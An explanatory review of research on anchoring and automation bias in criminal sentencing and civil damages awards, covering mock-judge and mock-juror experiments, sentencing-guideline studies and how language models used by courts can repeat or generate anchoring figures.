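# Anchoring when language models help judges set sentences and damages

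## Anchoring, automation bias and the numbers courts must choose

Anchoring is the tendency of people's judgments to shift towards a number they have already seen or heard. Psychologists have studied it since the 1970s, mostly with general-knowledge questions and prices. It matters in court because judges and juries often have to turn a view of a case into a figure, such as months in prison or a sum of money for pain, and they have usually heard other figures first. A prosecutor has proposed a sentence or a plaintiff has claimed a sum, both of which are called demands, and a statute may limit the award with a damages cap. Language models, which are AI systems that write answers, summaries and drafts, add another source of numbers because they can repeat a party's figure or propose a new one.

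In *Holcombe v. United States*, the judge had no formula for setting damages. In November 2017 a gunman killed 26 people and injured 22 at a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas. The Air Force, his former employer, had never reported his assault conviction to the FBI, and a report should have stopped him from buying the rifle. Judge Xavier Rodriguez found the government 60% liable and then had to value the losses of 80 claimants. The families' lawyers asked for $418 million and the Justice Department proposed $31.8 million, according to The Texas Tribune's *Air Force ordered to pay $230 million to Sutherland Springs shooting survivors* (2022). Rodriguez awarded more than $230 million. In 2023 the government tentatively settled with the families for less (Fortune, 2023).

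Non-economic damages compensate for harms such as grief and pain, which, unlike medical bills and lost wages, have no market price. The Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Government Faces Massive Civil Liability for Sutherland Springs Mass Shooting* (2022) quotes Judge Rodriguez as writing that "there is no satisfying way to determine the worth of these families' pain". He looked to awards in earlier cases for guidance and spent more than a hundred pages on the injuries of each family. Earlier awards can only partly narrow the range, because no two cases have the same facts.

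The award is also close to $224.9 million, the midpoint of the two sides' figures. That may be coincidence, or the judge may have learned something useful about the case from the two figures, or the figures may simply have pulled the award towards a point between them. One case can't show which explanation is right, because nobody can rerun the trial with a different demand.

Sentencing leaves a similar gap. *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006), a review of courtroom studies, reports that experienced judges who read the same rape case file reached decisions ranging from acquittal to five and a half years in prison.

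### The wheel of fortune and the anchoring index

In the best-known demonstration of anchoring, *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) asked people to estimate quantities such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The experimenters first spun a wheel of fortune in front of them to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the true percentage was higher or lower than that number, then gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 25 in the group that got a 10 and 45 in the group that got a 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not shrink the gap. The number from the wheel is the anchor, and the shift it causes is the anchoring effect.

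The anchoring index puts that shift on a common scale:

anchoring index = (typical answer after the high anchor − typical answer after the low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel, this gives (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10) = 20 ÷ 55, or about 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchor has no effect, and an index of 1 means people adopt the anchor. Suppose two groups of judges read the same file, except that the prosecutor asks for 12 months in one copy and 36 in the other. If the median sentences are 16 and 25 months, the index is 9 ÷ 24, or 0.375. Each extra month in the demand would then add about eleven days to the median sentence.

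The index can be low even when a higher claim multiplies the award. If a plaintiff raises a claim from $1 million to $101 million and the award rises from $1 million to $6 million, the index is only 0.05, although the award is six times as large. Damages for grief also have no true value to check an award against, unlike the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. In court, the index can therefore show that a number changed the outcome, but not which outcome was better.

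Researchers therefore need a baseline. Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, had a calibration group estimate each quantity without an anchor, and set the anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of that group's answers. The textbook chapter *Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, recommends anchors one standard deviation above and below the calibration group's average, and gives 20 participants as enough for a classroom demonstration. In a legal experiment, the calibration group would be judges who read the file with no demand. Without this group, a researcher can see that high and low demands lead to different sentences, but can't tell whether the high demand raised the sentence or the low one reduced it.

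People can produce their own anchors. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate a product. Students who saw the numbers in ascending order, from 1 × 2 × 3 up to 8, gave a median estimate of 512, and those who saw them in descending order gave a median of 2,250. The correct answer is 40,320. The students apparently worked out the first few steps and extrapolated from the result, but both groups extrapolated too little. A judge who starts from one earlier award and adjusts it could make the same kind of mistake even when no one has demanded a particular figure.

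### Why a number pulls

Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring as insufficient adjustment. A person who starts at 65 decides that this is too high, moves down and stops too soon, perhaps at the first value that seems acceptable, while a person who starts at 10 stops too soon on the way up. Englich points out that this does not explain why plausible anchors also influence estimates, since there is no reason to adjust an anchor that already seems acceptable. This weakness matters in court because most prosecutors' demands are plausible.

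The explanation also implies that people with less time to adjust should end up closer to the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, tested a formal version of this idea in four studies with 898 participants and could not confirm it. They would discard that version but still consider adjustment models the most promising line for future work.

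A rival theory, selective accessibility, attributes anchoring to memory. To compare a case with a demand for five years, a judge has to think of reasons it might deserve five years. Facts such as a weapon or an earlier conviction come to mind, and they are still there when the judge picks a sentence. If this is right, the anchor changes how the judge sees the facts.

According to the scale distortion theory, which Frederick and Mochon proposed in 2012, an anchor changes how large or small numbers seem but not how people see the facts. After talk of ten years, three years sounds short, so a judge who thinks a crime moderately serious chooses a higher number to express the same view. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues found that anchoring vanished in the two of their studies where participants answered on a visual scale or chose between two options. This may be relevant because it is roughly what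 one would expect if anchoring comes from how people use numerals, but they designed the studies to test something else.

People may also treat the number as information, and reasonably so. Asking whether a product costs more or less than $500 seems to imply that the price is somewhere near $500. In court, the number often is informative. A prosecutor has read the file, has seen many similar cases and knows the usual range, so a demand for five years is some evidence that the case is among the serious ones. A judge who moves a little towards that figure may be learning something about the case. A plaintiff's claim can likewise rest on medical evidence and past verdicts, but it can also rest on the lawyer's expectation that a larger claim brings a larger award. The judge has to guess how much of the figure reflects evidence and how much reflects tactics.

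A dice roll carries no information about a crime, so any shift towards the number rolled is a mistake. Some figures that lawyers use are not much more informative. In *Gregory v. Chohan* (2023), a Texas case about a death, counsel mentioned a $71 million fighter jet and a $186 million painting by Mark Rothko. Even if those prices are accurate, they are irrelevant to what the family lost. The court called this tactic "unsubstantiated anchoring", in a passage that The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, reproduces.

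If researchers vary a realistic demand and sentences follow it, some of the response may be justified. To isolate the unjustified part, they need a number that everyone knows is uninformative. Englich and colleagues therefore had lawyers roll dice to determine the demand, and the lawyers' sentences still moved towards it.

### How large the effect is

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* (Schley and Weingarten, 2026), a meta-analysis in *Management Science*, gives the broadest estimate of the effect. The average across its 2,601 effect sizes is a Hedges' g of 0.825 (95% confidence interval 0.765 to 0.884), which is large by the usual conventions in psychology. Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the spread of answers within the groups (the standard deviation), corrected for small samples. If sentences for one case file had a standard deviation of six months,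 a g of 0.825 would put the groups' average sentences about five months apart.

Journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, and this publication bias inflates averages. Schley and Weingarten found a lot of publication bias in anchoring research, but the anchoring effect stayed large after they corrected for it. An earlier preprint of their work, *50 Years of Anchoring*, described the reduction from the corrections as "small". Anchoring seems to have a weaker effect on prices. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) pooled 53 studies of what people would pay or accept for a good, a field where strong early results were followed by weaker and less consistent ones.

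The average effect of 0.825 is also a poor guide to any particular courtroom. About 94% of the variation between the results that Schley and Weingarten collected reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. Effects shrink or vanish when people see a number without comparing it with the thing they are judging, when the anchor is on a different dimension (such as a weight before a price), and when people know that the number is random. Effects also tend to be smaller when people have incentives for accuracy, when there is a deliberate attempt to debias them, and when the anchor comes with a hint about the direction of the true value.

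Some of these patterns may only reflect which researchers ran which studies. *50 Years of Anchoring* therefore added a preregistered experiment with 1,968 participants, in which the researchers fixed their plan in advance and varied the conditions themselves. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* gives the results in more detail. Debiasing and less informative anchors reduced the effect. Mental load and more extreme anchors increased it, and people who felt they knew more about the subject shifted less toward the anchor. Incentives and directional hints made little or no difference, contrary to the meta-analysis. The experiment is the better evidence on this point, and it agrees with Tversky and Kahneman's finding that paying people for accuracy did not reduce anchoring. It would therefore be unwise to rely on a judge's wish to get the sentence right as protection against anchoring.

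The overall pattern fits adjustment, or the idea that an anchor has more effect when a person's own estimate is vague, better than it fits selective accessibility. It also gives the information account some support, since numbers that look relevant have more effect than numbers that don't. This is awkward for courts, because a prosecutor's demand looks very relevant, and so does a figure from a computer system that has apparently processed the whole case file.

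A court also could not screen for people who resist anchors. In *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues used more than 50,000 anchored estimates and found that the available measures do not reliably identify who is susceptible.

### Advice from a machine

When a number comes from software, anchoring can occur alongside automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when it is wrong. Automation bias concerns the source of the output, whereas anchoring concerns the number. A clerk who files an AI summary without noticing that it omits the defendant's illness shows automation bias, though no number is involved. A judge who distrusts the software completely can still choose a sentence closer to the 40 months it suggests. Researchers can separate the two effects by showing everyone the same figure and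 changing only its stated source.

Studies of advice use their own measure, the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves from a first estimate towards the advice, as a share of the gap between the two. A judge who first thinks of 24 months, sees a suggestion of 36 and settles on 30 has a weight of advice of (30 − 24) ÷ (36 − 24) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the judge ignored the advice, and 1 means the judge adopted it fully. If the judge's estimate and the advice were equally reliable and independent of each other, splitting the difference would be sensible, so a weight of 0.5 is not necessarily too much.

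The measure works only if the judge commits to an estimate before seeing the advice. If the software's figure comes first, there is no initial estimate to compare with the final one, and researchers can detect the figure's influence only by comparing judges who saw different figures.

### How a language model produces a figure

A language model on its own produces a recommended sentence by generating text, not by looking it up in a table. The software splits the prompt (the instructions plus any documents the user adds) into tokens, which are words, parts of words or short runs of digits. A network with billions of numerical settings, fixed during training, then computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. After "an appropriate sentence would be", the network might give 24 months a probability of 40%, 30 months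 25% and 36 months 20%. The software usually picks at random according to these probabilities, so the same case file can yield 24 months on one run and 36 on the next.

Many recent models generate pages of reasoning before they answer, and some can search a database or run a calculation. This helps a great deal on tasks where answers can be checked, such as mathematics, and developers train models heavily on those tasks. Damages for a family's pain cannot be checked in the same way. The model's reasoning about them is also generated text, and the final figure depends on it.

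Everything in the prompt affects the model's probabilities, including a line such as "the prosecution requests 60 months". Only what the model learned in training lets it treat that line as one side's argument and the medical report as evidence. Because training rewards good prediction, it may well favour using the request. Englich cites analyses of real court files in which judges gave prosecutors' requests heavy weight, so in text about sentencing the request is a good predictor of the sentence.

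Summarising is the least conspicuous use of a model in a judge's work. A summary of a long file has to leave things out, and it may include the plaintiff's $5 million figure but omit the defence's reasons for a much lower sum. In legal research, the model's choice of comparable cases sets the range that the judge sees, and a list that leans towards large awards works like a high anchor even if every case on it is real. A draft judgment goes further because it can already contain a figure and several paragraphs of reasons for it. A judge can also ask the model directly for a number.

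These uses can also hide where a number came from. Suppose the prosecutor asks for 36 months, and a model whose prompt includes that request outputs 34. The judge sees that the figures are close, treats the model's as independent support for the prosecutor's, and so counts the prosecutor's number twice.

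## How sentencing demands move judges

The sentence a prosecutor asks for can influence the one a judge gives, even when no software is involved. The best-known evidence comes from experiments that the psychologists Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack ran in Germany in the 2000s. Their participants were judges, prosecutors and junior lawyers rather than the undergraduates used in much psychology research.

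In each experiment, all participants read the same case file, with witness statements, expert opinions and the relevant passages of the penal code. They then saw one of two numbers and chose a sentence. Only the number differed between the groups, so any systematic difference in their sentences must come from it.

### The prosecutor's demand

Englich and Mussweiler published the first study in 2001, using a rape case. The participants were 19 young trial judges with an average of about nine months' experience, according to the teaching site InThinking. One group learned that the prosecutor wanted 34 months, and the other that the prosecutor wanted two. The high demand raised the average sentence by more than 50% (Bennett, 2014, *Confronting Cognitive “Anchoring Effect” and “Blind Spot” Biases In Federal Sentencing*). In another experiment from the same paper, demands of 34 and 12 months led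 to mean sentences of 24.41 and 17.64 months (Berthet, 2022, *The Impact of Cognitive Biases on Professionals’ Decision-Making*), an anchoring index of 0.31.

The first experiment had only 19 people in two groups, so one or two unusually severe judges could have shifted a group's mean by several months. Alone, it would be weak evidence, but other participants showed the same pattern, including trial judges who averaged more than 15 years' experience. Englich reports that experienced judges differed from novices only in feeling much more certain about their sentences, and that this certainty was unrelated to how far the number had moved them. Samples this small could easily miss a modest benefit of experience, so it is safer to conclude only that experience does not remove the effect.

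### Numbers from people with no authority

Judges might follow prosecutors because prosecutors know what sentences such crimes usually get. To test this, Englich and Mussweiler had a first-year computer science student propose the sentence. The proposal still strongly influenced experienced trial judges.

In a later experiment, participants imagined that a journalist phoned and asked whether the sentence would be higher or lower than one year or, for other participants, three years. The researchers told them not to answer the journalist. Bennett gives the mean sentences as 25.43 months for the one-year question and 33.38 months for the three-year question, an anchoring index of 0.33, about the same as for the prosecutor. Englich got a similar result with a spectator who shouted either "Set him free!" or a demand for five years.

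Imhoff and Nickolaus (2021), in *Combined Anchoring*, object that journalists and hecklers rarely interrupt real judges as they did in the German experiments. Their more serious objection is that the German researchers usually asked participants whether the number was too high or too low before asking for a sentence, which no court requires of a judge. Englich's own paper on the heckler showed that the effect can disappear without this question. That fits the wider finding that anchors have less effect when people don't compare them with what they are judging. This objection may matter less for a prosecutor's demand than for a heckler's shout, since a judge who has to explain why a sentence departs from the demand must compare the two anyway.

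### Rolling dice for a sentence

In one experiment in *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006), judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience considered the case of a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. They saw a demand for either three or nine months on probation, with a note that the number was random and reflected no legal expertise. The group that saw nine months still gave longer sentences.

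Some participants might not have believed the note, so in the next experiment junior lawyers themselves rolled dice, which the researchers had loaded to produce a three or a nine. Each lawyer wrote the result into the questionnaire as the prosecutor's demand, judged whether it was too high or too low, and then passed sentence. The mean sentence was 5.28 months after a three and 7.81 months after a nine, an anchoring index of 0.42. Afterwards, 79% said that the number had been irrelevant to their decision. Englich suggests that the other 21% may have noticed that the dice had influenced them, without necessarily thinking that dice should count.

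To look for the mechanism, the researchers timed participants after the roll as they sorted words into incriminating and exculpatory ones. Participants recognised the incriminating words much faster after a high number. This supports the theory of selective accessibility, in which a high demand brings to mind reasons for a severe sentence. It doesn't prove that those thoughts lengthened the sentences, because the dice could have affected word recognition and sentencing separately.

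The dice result has not held in every study. Imhoff and Nickolaus cite a 2015 study by Glöckner and Englich in which relevant anchors moved judgments but clearly irrelevant ones had no effect. This casts doubt on whether a random number always moves a lawyer's judgment by 0.42 of the number's size, although the original experiment shows that it can. Researchers have since also tested a language model on the dice problem.

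### The defence's answer

In a real trial the defence also proposes a sentence. German prosecutors speak first, and the law guarantees the defendant the last word, which should help the defence. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2005), in *The Last Word in Court*, tested whether it does.

Defence lawyers read the rape file and a prosecutor's demand for either 12 or 34 months, then made their own recommendations, which ranged from acquittal to 30 months. Those who had seen the higher demand recommended higher sentences for their own client. None of them said they had tried to adapt to the prosecutor. They said they had tried to get probation, an acquittal or the lowest possible sentence. These answers are weak evidence about the cause, because lawyers can't report anchoring if it works outside awareness, and a lawyer who asks for a little more to stay credible after a severe demand may not think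 of that as adapting.

The researchers then gave each prosecutor's demand, with the defence lawyer's reply, to a second group of judges and prosecutors, whose sentences also moved towards the prosecutor's demand. A mediation analysis, which statistically divides an effect between possible routes, attributed most of the shift to the defence's figure. The prosecutor's demand had therefore reached them both directly and through the defence lawyer's reply.

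Englich concluded that defendants might do better if the defence spoke first. In her unpublished experiments with Rost, judges gave lower sentences in the rape case when the defence's demand came first. In the shoplifting case, the defence always asked for one month, and whether the prosecutor asked for three or nine months affected the sentence only if the prosecutor spoke first. The experiments also varied the quality of the defence's arguments. Participants could tell strong arguments from weak ones, but the difference did not show up in their sentences.

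### Both demands count, in either order

Imhoff and Nickolaus ran a much larger test of whether the order of the demands matters. They preregistered three theories' predictions about whether the first demand, the last demand or the average of the two would have the most influence. They then gave 475 German law students a manslaughter case in which a man killed a rival in a bar with a glass bottle. The students read both closing speeches and chose a prison sentence, without first being asked to judge the demands. The law allowed one to ten years, or up to 15 in severe cases.

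| Prosecution's demand | Defence's demand | Mean sentence, prosecution first | Mean sentence, defence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 months | 75 months | 89.5 months | 87.9 months |
| 153 months | 75 months | 102.9 months | 102.6 months |
| 153 months | 27 months | 84.7 months | 85.8 months |

When the prosecution asked for 48 months more and the defence's figure stayed the same, sentences rose by 13 to 15 months. When the defence asked for 48 months more, they rose by 17 to 18 months. The anchoring indices are therefore about 0.3 for the prosecution and a little over 0.35 for the defence. Order made no difference to the average sentence across the three pairs of demands, which was about 92 months either way.

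This is the best evidence on whether the order of demands matters, because the sample is large and the researchers fixed their predictions in advance. The students could turn back to the first demand, which might have hidden an effect of order. Imhoff and Nickolaus reply that judges also have both demands in their notes when they decide. However, the students were not judges, and no real defendant was going to prison. The study also had no group without demands, so it can't show what sentences the students would have given if nobody had proposed a figure.

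Imhoff and Nickolaus's result also doesn't contradict the 2005 finding that defence lawyers shift their demands towards the prosecutor's. They chose the defence's figures themselves, so their study could not detect such a shift. They think experienced lawyers are unlikely to do this, but they give no data for it, and the 2005 study used legal professionals. Both results can be true if a defence figure can offset the prosecutor's, but defence lawyers tend to set theirs too high after hearing the prosecutor's demand.

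Demands of 105 and 75 months produced the same average sentence as demands of 153 and 27 months, which have the same midpoint, but individual sentences varied more when the demands were further apart. When the prosecution's demand came first, the standard deviation was 14 months for the close pair and 31 for the distant pair. Imhoff and Nickolaus infer that some students started from the high demand and others from the low one, and that few started from the midpoint. If judges do the same, extreme demands from both sides may leave the average sentence unchanged but make any one defendant's sentence depend more on chance.

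### When it is reasonable to follow a demand

Imhoff and Nickolaus accept that their students may have been using the demands reasonably, as expert advice. The experiments with the dice and the computer science student don't show how much of the response to a genuine demand is a mistake. To measure that, researchers would have to give one group a figure from a prosecutor, another group the same figure from dice, and a third group no figure. The 2015 study supports the view that the response is reasonable, because only relevant numbers had an effect. The 2006 experiments are evidence against that view, because the index for dice was no smaller than for real demands, but the cases and participants differed too much for a direct comparison.

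The participants in these experiments had the whole file, so the prosecutor knew no extra facts about the crime. They could still learn about the usual penalty from the demand, which would matter most to students and new judges. But even when it is reasonable for each judge to follow the prosecutor, the result can be unfair, because two people who did the same thing could serve different sentences if one had a harsher prosecutor.

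Demands may also have less effect in criminal cases than in civil ones, according to *anchoring effects might have undesirable consequences*, Palo Alto University's summary of a meta-analysis of legal anchoring.

### Sentencing guidelines and their mistakes

Participants in sentencing experiments face no defendant and no court review, and they have little reason to think as hard as they would at work. Court records show real decisions, but they make it hard to tell why judges follow a recommendation. Berthet describes a study in which judges setting bail considered factors such as the defendant's criminal record in fictitious cases, but relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation in real ones. The recommendation may have anchored them, or the prosecutors may have already taken the same facts into account. Separating these explanations requires a number that changes while the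 case stays the same.

Many US states have sentencing guidelines, under which officials score the crime and the defendant's record and read a recommended range from a table. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012), in *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion*, studied calculation errors in Maryland, where the guidelines are voluntary and roughly one worksheet in ten contained a mistake. A mistake changes the recommendation but not the crime, so if sentences follow the mistake, the judge is responding to the number itself.

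For drug offences, sentences followed the mistakes, with an effect roughly half the size of the overall correlation between recommendations and sentences. The other half presumably arises because judges and guidelines rate the seriousness of cases similarly. For violent offences, judges responded more to errors that made the recommendation too low than to those that made it too high. Bushway and colleagues found no direct effect for property offences, perhaps because judges see so many of them that they have a firm view of the right sentence. The method depends on mistakes being accidental. If a lawyer filled in the worksheet wrongly on purpose because a case seemed to deserve leniency, the error would reflect the merits of the case. Even so, the study provides stronger evidence than any of the experiments that an official number affects real sentences, and it suggests that the effect varies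 a lot with the type of case.

Bennett, a federal judge in Iowa who had sentenced more than 4,000 people, thinks the federal guidelines also anchor judges. The guidelines give a sentencing range for each combination of 43 offence levels and six categories of criminal history. These ranges were mandatory until 2005, when the Supreme Court made them advisory in *United States v. Booker*, but judges must still begin by calculating the range. Many judges disliked the guidelines and could now depart from them, yet average sentences hardly changed. Bennett thinks the main reason is that judges calculate the range so early that it anchors everything after it. *Challenging Sentencing Guidelines With Comparable Cases* (Yaeger, 2021) reports that in 2020 the US Sentencing Commission still found that the guidelines had a substantial influence on sentences.

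Anchoring is only one possible explanation for this stability. Appeal courts may presume that a sentence within the range is reasonable, so a judge who stays inside it runs less risk of reversal. Some judges probably agree with the ranges, and others may value consistency with their colleagues more than their own view of a case. Even so, in fiscal year 2011 judges sentenced 18.6% of defendants below the range without a request from the government, and 1.9% above it. Bennett's figures show that the guidelines still influence sentences, but they can't show how much of that influence is unconscious.

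He proposes changing the order of the report that probation officers write before sentencing. The judge would first read about the defendant's history and the other factors a judge must consider, then write down a preliminary range before seeing the guideline range. If courts kept both figures, researchers could measure how far the guidelines move each judge, the way they measure the weight of advice.

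A guideline also differs from a prosecutor's demand because it is partly meant to pull judges toward a common standard. *The Effects of Voluntary and Presumptive Sentencing Guidelines*, a Texas Law Review article, found that state guidelines can reduce differences between judges, racial disparities, and sentence length. A shared anchor can make sentences more equal, but it also spreads any error in the guideline to every case it covers.

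### Sentences after a murder case

Numbers from one case might also affect the next. *Judicial Scarring* (Srinivasan, 2023) examined 117,915 felony sentences that 56 judges passed in Cook County, Illinois, between 2011 and 2022. First-degree murder there carries 20 to 60 years, and sometimes life. A judge who has just imposed such a sentence might be anchored by it and give the next defendant a longer one. Or what psychologists call a contrast effect might make an ordinary robbery look mild after a murder, leading to a shorter sentence.

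To find out which happens, Srinivasan tracked judges' sentences before and after they sentenced a murderer, and compared them with the sentences of colleagues in the same courthouse who had no murder sentencing at the time. The two groups gave similar sentences beforehand, after adjustments for the charge and the defendant's age, sex and race. In the ten days afterwards, the judges who had sentenced a murderer gave sentences 97 days longer than their colleagues did, a gap equal to 13% of the average sentence. Over the following 90 days the gap was 37 days. About 6% of defendants came before a judge within ten days of a murder sentencing, so the effect reaches many people unconnected to the murder.

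The comparison has weaknesses. Judges might put off their harder cases until after the murder sentencing, and the share of serious charges did rise by about two percentage points in those ten days. Srinivasan controls for the class of charge but can't rule out that the cases were also worse in ways the data don't record. Courts usually schedule hearings weeks or months ahead, with the agreement of both sides, which makes such delays less likely. The records also don't give the dates of earlier hearings in each murder case, so those hearings may account for part of the effect.

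Srinivasan calls the effect "anchoring-like" because a murder case exposes a judge to more than a number. The judge may become angry or frightened, or may temporarily believe that violent crime is more common. The increase was 186 days larger for defendants of the same race as the murderer than for other defendants. A number alone should affect all similar sentences about equally, so this difference suggests that judges were remembering the murderer as well as the length of the sentence.

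## How claims and caps move damages awards

Jurors who have to put a sum on pain often have no legal minimum or maximum to work within, while judges passing sentence usually have both. *Psychological issues in the civil trial* (Greene, 2009) lists disfigurement, emotional distress and the loss of enjoyment of life among the harms that non-economic damages cover. Model federal instructions in the US require only that compensation be "fair and reasonable, neither inadequate nor excessive". Hans, Reed and colleagues, in *Guiding Jurors’ Damage Award Decisions*, cite interviews in which jurors said they had looked for guidance and couldn't get any.

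### From a sense of harm to a sum

In 2011 Hans and Reyna proposed an account of how jurors arrive at damages awards. It builds on fuzzy-trace theory, according to which people remember both the exact details of what they learn and its gist, but mostly decide by the gist. In their account, a juror decides whether the plaintiff deserves anything and whether the right award would be low, medium or high, and needs a figure to match. That figure may come from everyday life, where people already think of certain sums as large or small, or from numbers presented at trial, such as the medical costs, the lost wages and the plaintiff's claim.

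On this account, two jurors can agree completely about an injury and still be far apart in dollars. Suppose both think a concussion deserves a "medium" award. If one has the price of a car in mind and the other the price of a house, their figures may differ by a factor of ten. The plaintiff's claim gives both the same starting number. Hans, Helm and Reyna (2018), in *From Meaning to Money*, add that a dollar scale has no upper end, which makes awards vary more.

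In three experiments with 197 students, 476 online workers and another 391 students, Hans, Reed and colleagues tested how guidance from a plaintiff's lawyer affects damages awards. The mock jurors read about a plaintiff with either mild or severe concussion injuries and awarded a sum for pain and suffering. Some received no guidance, while others got a scale of severity in words, dollar figures, or both. Even without guidance, people recognised which injuries were worse and gave more for them. The dollar figures reduced the spread of awards for severe injuries in all three experiments, but they didn't make awards follow severity more closely.

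So the jurors mainly needed help choosing a dollar amount. Kahneman and colleagues found something similar in 1998 for punitive damages, which punish a defendant for malicious or outrageous conduct. People largely agreed on how outrageous the conduct was and how much punishment it deserved, but their dollar awards were erratic. But less scatter is an improvement only if the lawyer's figures are sensible, because jurors who all start from the same inflated number will also give similar awards.

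### Bigger claims, bigger awards

In "The More You Ask For, the More You Get" (1996), Chapman and Bornstein gave people a description of a personal injury case and changed only the sum the plaintiff's lawyer requested. The requests included $20,000, $5 million and $1 billion. Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie (2015), in *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, cite the result as evidence that awards keep rising even when requests become ridiculous.

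The experiment had only 11 to 14 participants for each comparison between a higher request and the lowest one, according to *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, a meta-analysis by Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues (2021). They calculate effects of 1.23, 1.94 and 2.47 in Cohen's d, which is Hedges' g without the correction for small samples. These numbers are very rough because so few people took part. But Malouff and Schutte (1989) had nearly 80 people in each comparison and got effects between 1.06 and 2.53, so the small sample isn't the reason the effect looks large.

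Chapman and Bornstein also found that a higher request raised the award without making people think the plaintiff had suffered more. This fits Hans and Reyna's model and the scale distortion theory, in which an anchor changes only how large numbers seem. Selective accessibility explains it less well, because a juror who had been thinking of reasons for a $5 million award should also think the injury was worse.

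It also weakens one argument for following the claim, that jurors learn from it how badly the plaintiff was hurt. They might still learn roughly what courts pay, but only from someone who wants a high award.

Some researchers think that a plaintiff can ask for too much. Marti and Wissler (2000) had mock jurors respond to requests of $1.5 million, $15 million and $25 million for pain and suffering. Plaintiff Magazine's *The psychology of asking a jury for a damage award*, an advice article for plaintiffs' lawyers, reports that the $1.5 million request led to the lowest awards and the $15 million request led to higher ones, but people reacted badly to $25 million as overreaching. LexBlog's *Anchors Aweigh* (2014), written by a lawyer, similarly says that lawyers tend to be careful with claims for compensation, because jurors feel able to judge what an injury deserves and may turn against someone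 who wants $20 million for a minor one.

It is hard to reconcile a penalty for requesting $25 million with awards that still rise when the request is $1 billion. The cases differed, and a request that seems greedy for one injury may seem fair for another. In the meta-analysis, medium-sized anchors had the largest effects. Among experiments with a control group that saw no number, their d was 0.59, against 0.19 for very high anchors. But only five results involved very high anchors, and the difference is not statistically significant. Bystranowski and colleagues conclude that very high demands lose some of their force but still pull awards up. This gives a plaintiff's lawyer good reason to ask for a large sum, though not necessarily $1 billion.

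### Does a lower figure from the defence help?

When a plaintiff asks for millions, defence lawyers can name a much lower sum, but the jury may take this as an admission that the defendant owes something. The lawyers can instead ignore the claim, but then the plaintiff's figure is the only one the jury hears. Campbell, Chao and colleagues (2016) point out in *Countering the Plaintiff's Anchor* that lawyers had been choosing between these strategies without any rigorous test of them.

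In one experiment, researchers showed mock jurors a shortened medical malpractice trial with one of six sets of arguments about damages. The sets paired different demands by the plaintiff with different responses by the defence to separate the effect of each. In their meta-analysis, Bystranowski and colleagues calculate effects of 1.71 and 1.19 for the plaintiff's higher demand over the lower one, in groups of about a hundred people. These are among the larger effects they found, and the experiment was one of the more realistic ones.

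There is less evidence on the defence's figure. In an unpublished experiment by Decker (2007), the defence offered zero, $80,000 or $200,000. The first two offers had effects of 0.09 and 0.11, too small to distinguish from zero with about 140 people in each comparison, and the third had an effect of 0.41. In the meta-analysis, the four results for a defendant's counter-offer average 0.24, compared with 0.82 for a plaintiff's claim.

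Pooled results are mixed on whether a competing number weakens an anchor. In experiments that compared an anchor with no anchor, the effect was 0.63 when the anchor stood alone and 0.40 with a competing number. In experiments that compared a high anchor with a low one, the effect was larger with a competing number (1.18 against 0.84), though that difference could easily be due to chance. In Imhoff and Nickolaus's study of a criminal case, law students gave the defence's figure at least as much weight as the prosecution's. The defence's figure won't necessarily carry as much weight in a civil case, perhaps because a prosecutor's demand and a defence lawyer's reply must both fit within the same statutory range, while a plaintiff's claim can be any size.

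### What real jurors do with a claim

Mock jurors read a short file alone, and nobody has to pay what they award. Diamond, Murphy and colleagues (2011), in *Damage Anchors on Real Juries*, instead studied real juries as they deliberated. In 31 cases with 33 plaintiffs where the jury awarded damages, they examined how jurors reacted to what both sides' lawyers requested or conceded. The jurors were "critical consumers" of the lawyers' suggestions and often rejected the plaintiff's claim.

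This is a useful correction to experiments in which people seem to accept any figure. Jurors can tell each other that a claim is absurd. But a jury that rejects a claim of $5 million as greedy and awards $1 million might have awarded $300,000 if it had never heard the claim. Most of the lawyers who rolled dice for Englich also said that the number had been irrelevant to their decision. The thirty-one real trials can't show whether the claims affected the awards, because nobody varied the claims, and lawyers ask for more when injuries are worse. Bystranowski and colleagues count the study as support for anchoring in real cases, which is compatible with jurors having argued about the claims and rejected many of them.

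Some jurors deliberately use the numbers they are given. After a 1999 experiment on punitive damages, some mock jurors told Hastie and colleagues that they had based their calculations on figures from the defendant's financial statement. The plaintiff's request also affected the awards, with an effect size of 0.71 among 173 people.

### Judges and stray numbers

Judges decide many damages cases without a jury, and some review jury awards. In an experiment that is part of the work discussed in *Judging by Heuristic* (2002), Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich tested federal magistrate judges with a number that gave no information about the value of the case. The number was $75,000, and US federal courts hear ordinary disputes between citizens of different states only if more than that is at stake. The judges read about an injured plaintiff and chose an award. Some first had to rule on a motion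 in which the defendant argued that the case fell short of the $75,000 minimum.

The motion had no merit, because the injuries were plainly worth more. Judges who did not see it awarded a mean of $1,249,000, and judges who did see it awarded $882,000, which is 29% less. The plaintiff would have lost $367,000 because of an argument that the judge had rejected. In the meta-analysis, the effect is moderate (d = 0.42, 116 judges), and its confidence interval only just excludes zero.

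In the experiment, as in law, a judge ruling on the motion has to decide whether the case is worth more or less than an arbitrary number. The experiment therefore also helps to answer an objection to the German sentencing studies, that no court asks judges to make such a comparison. A clerk or language model summarising the file would probably mention the motion too, since the judge has to rule on it.

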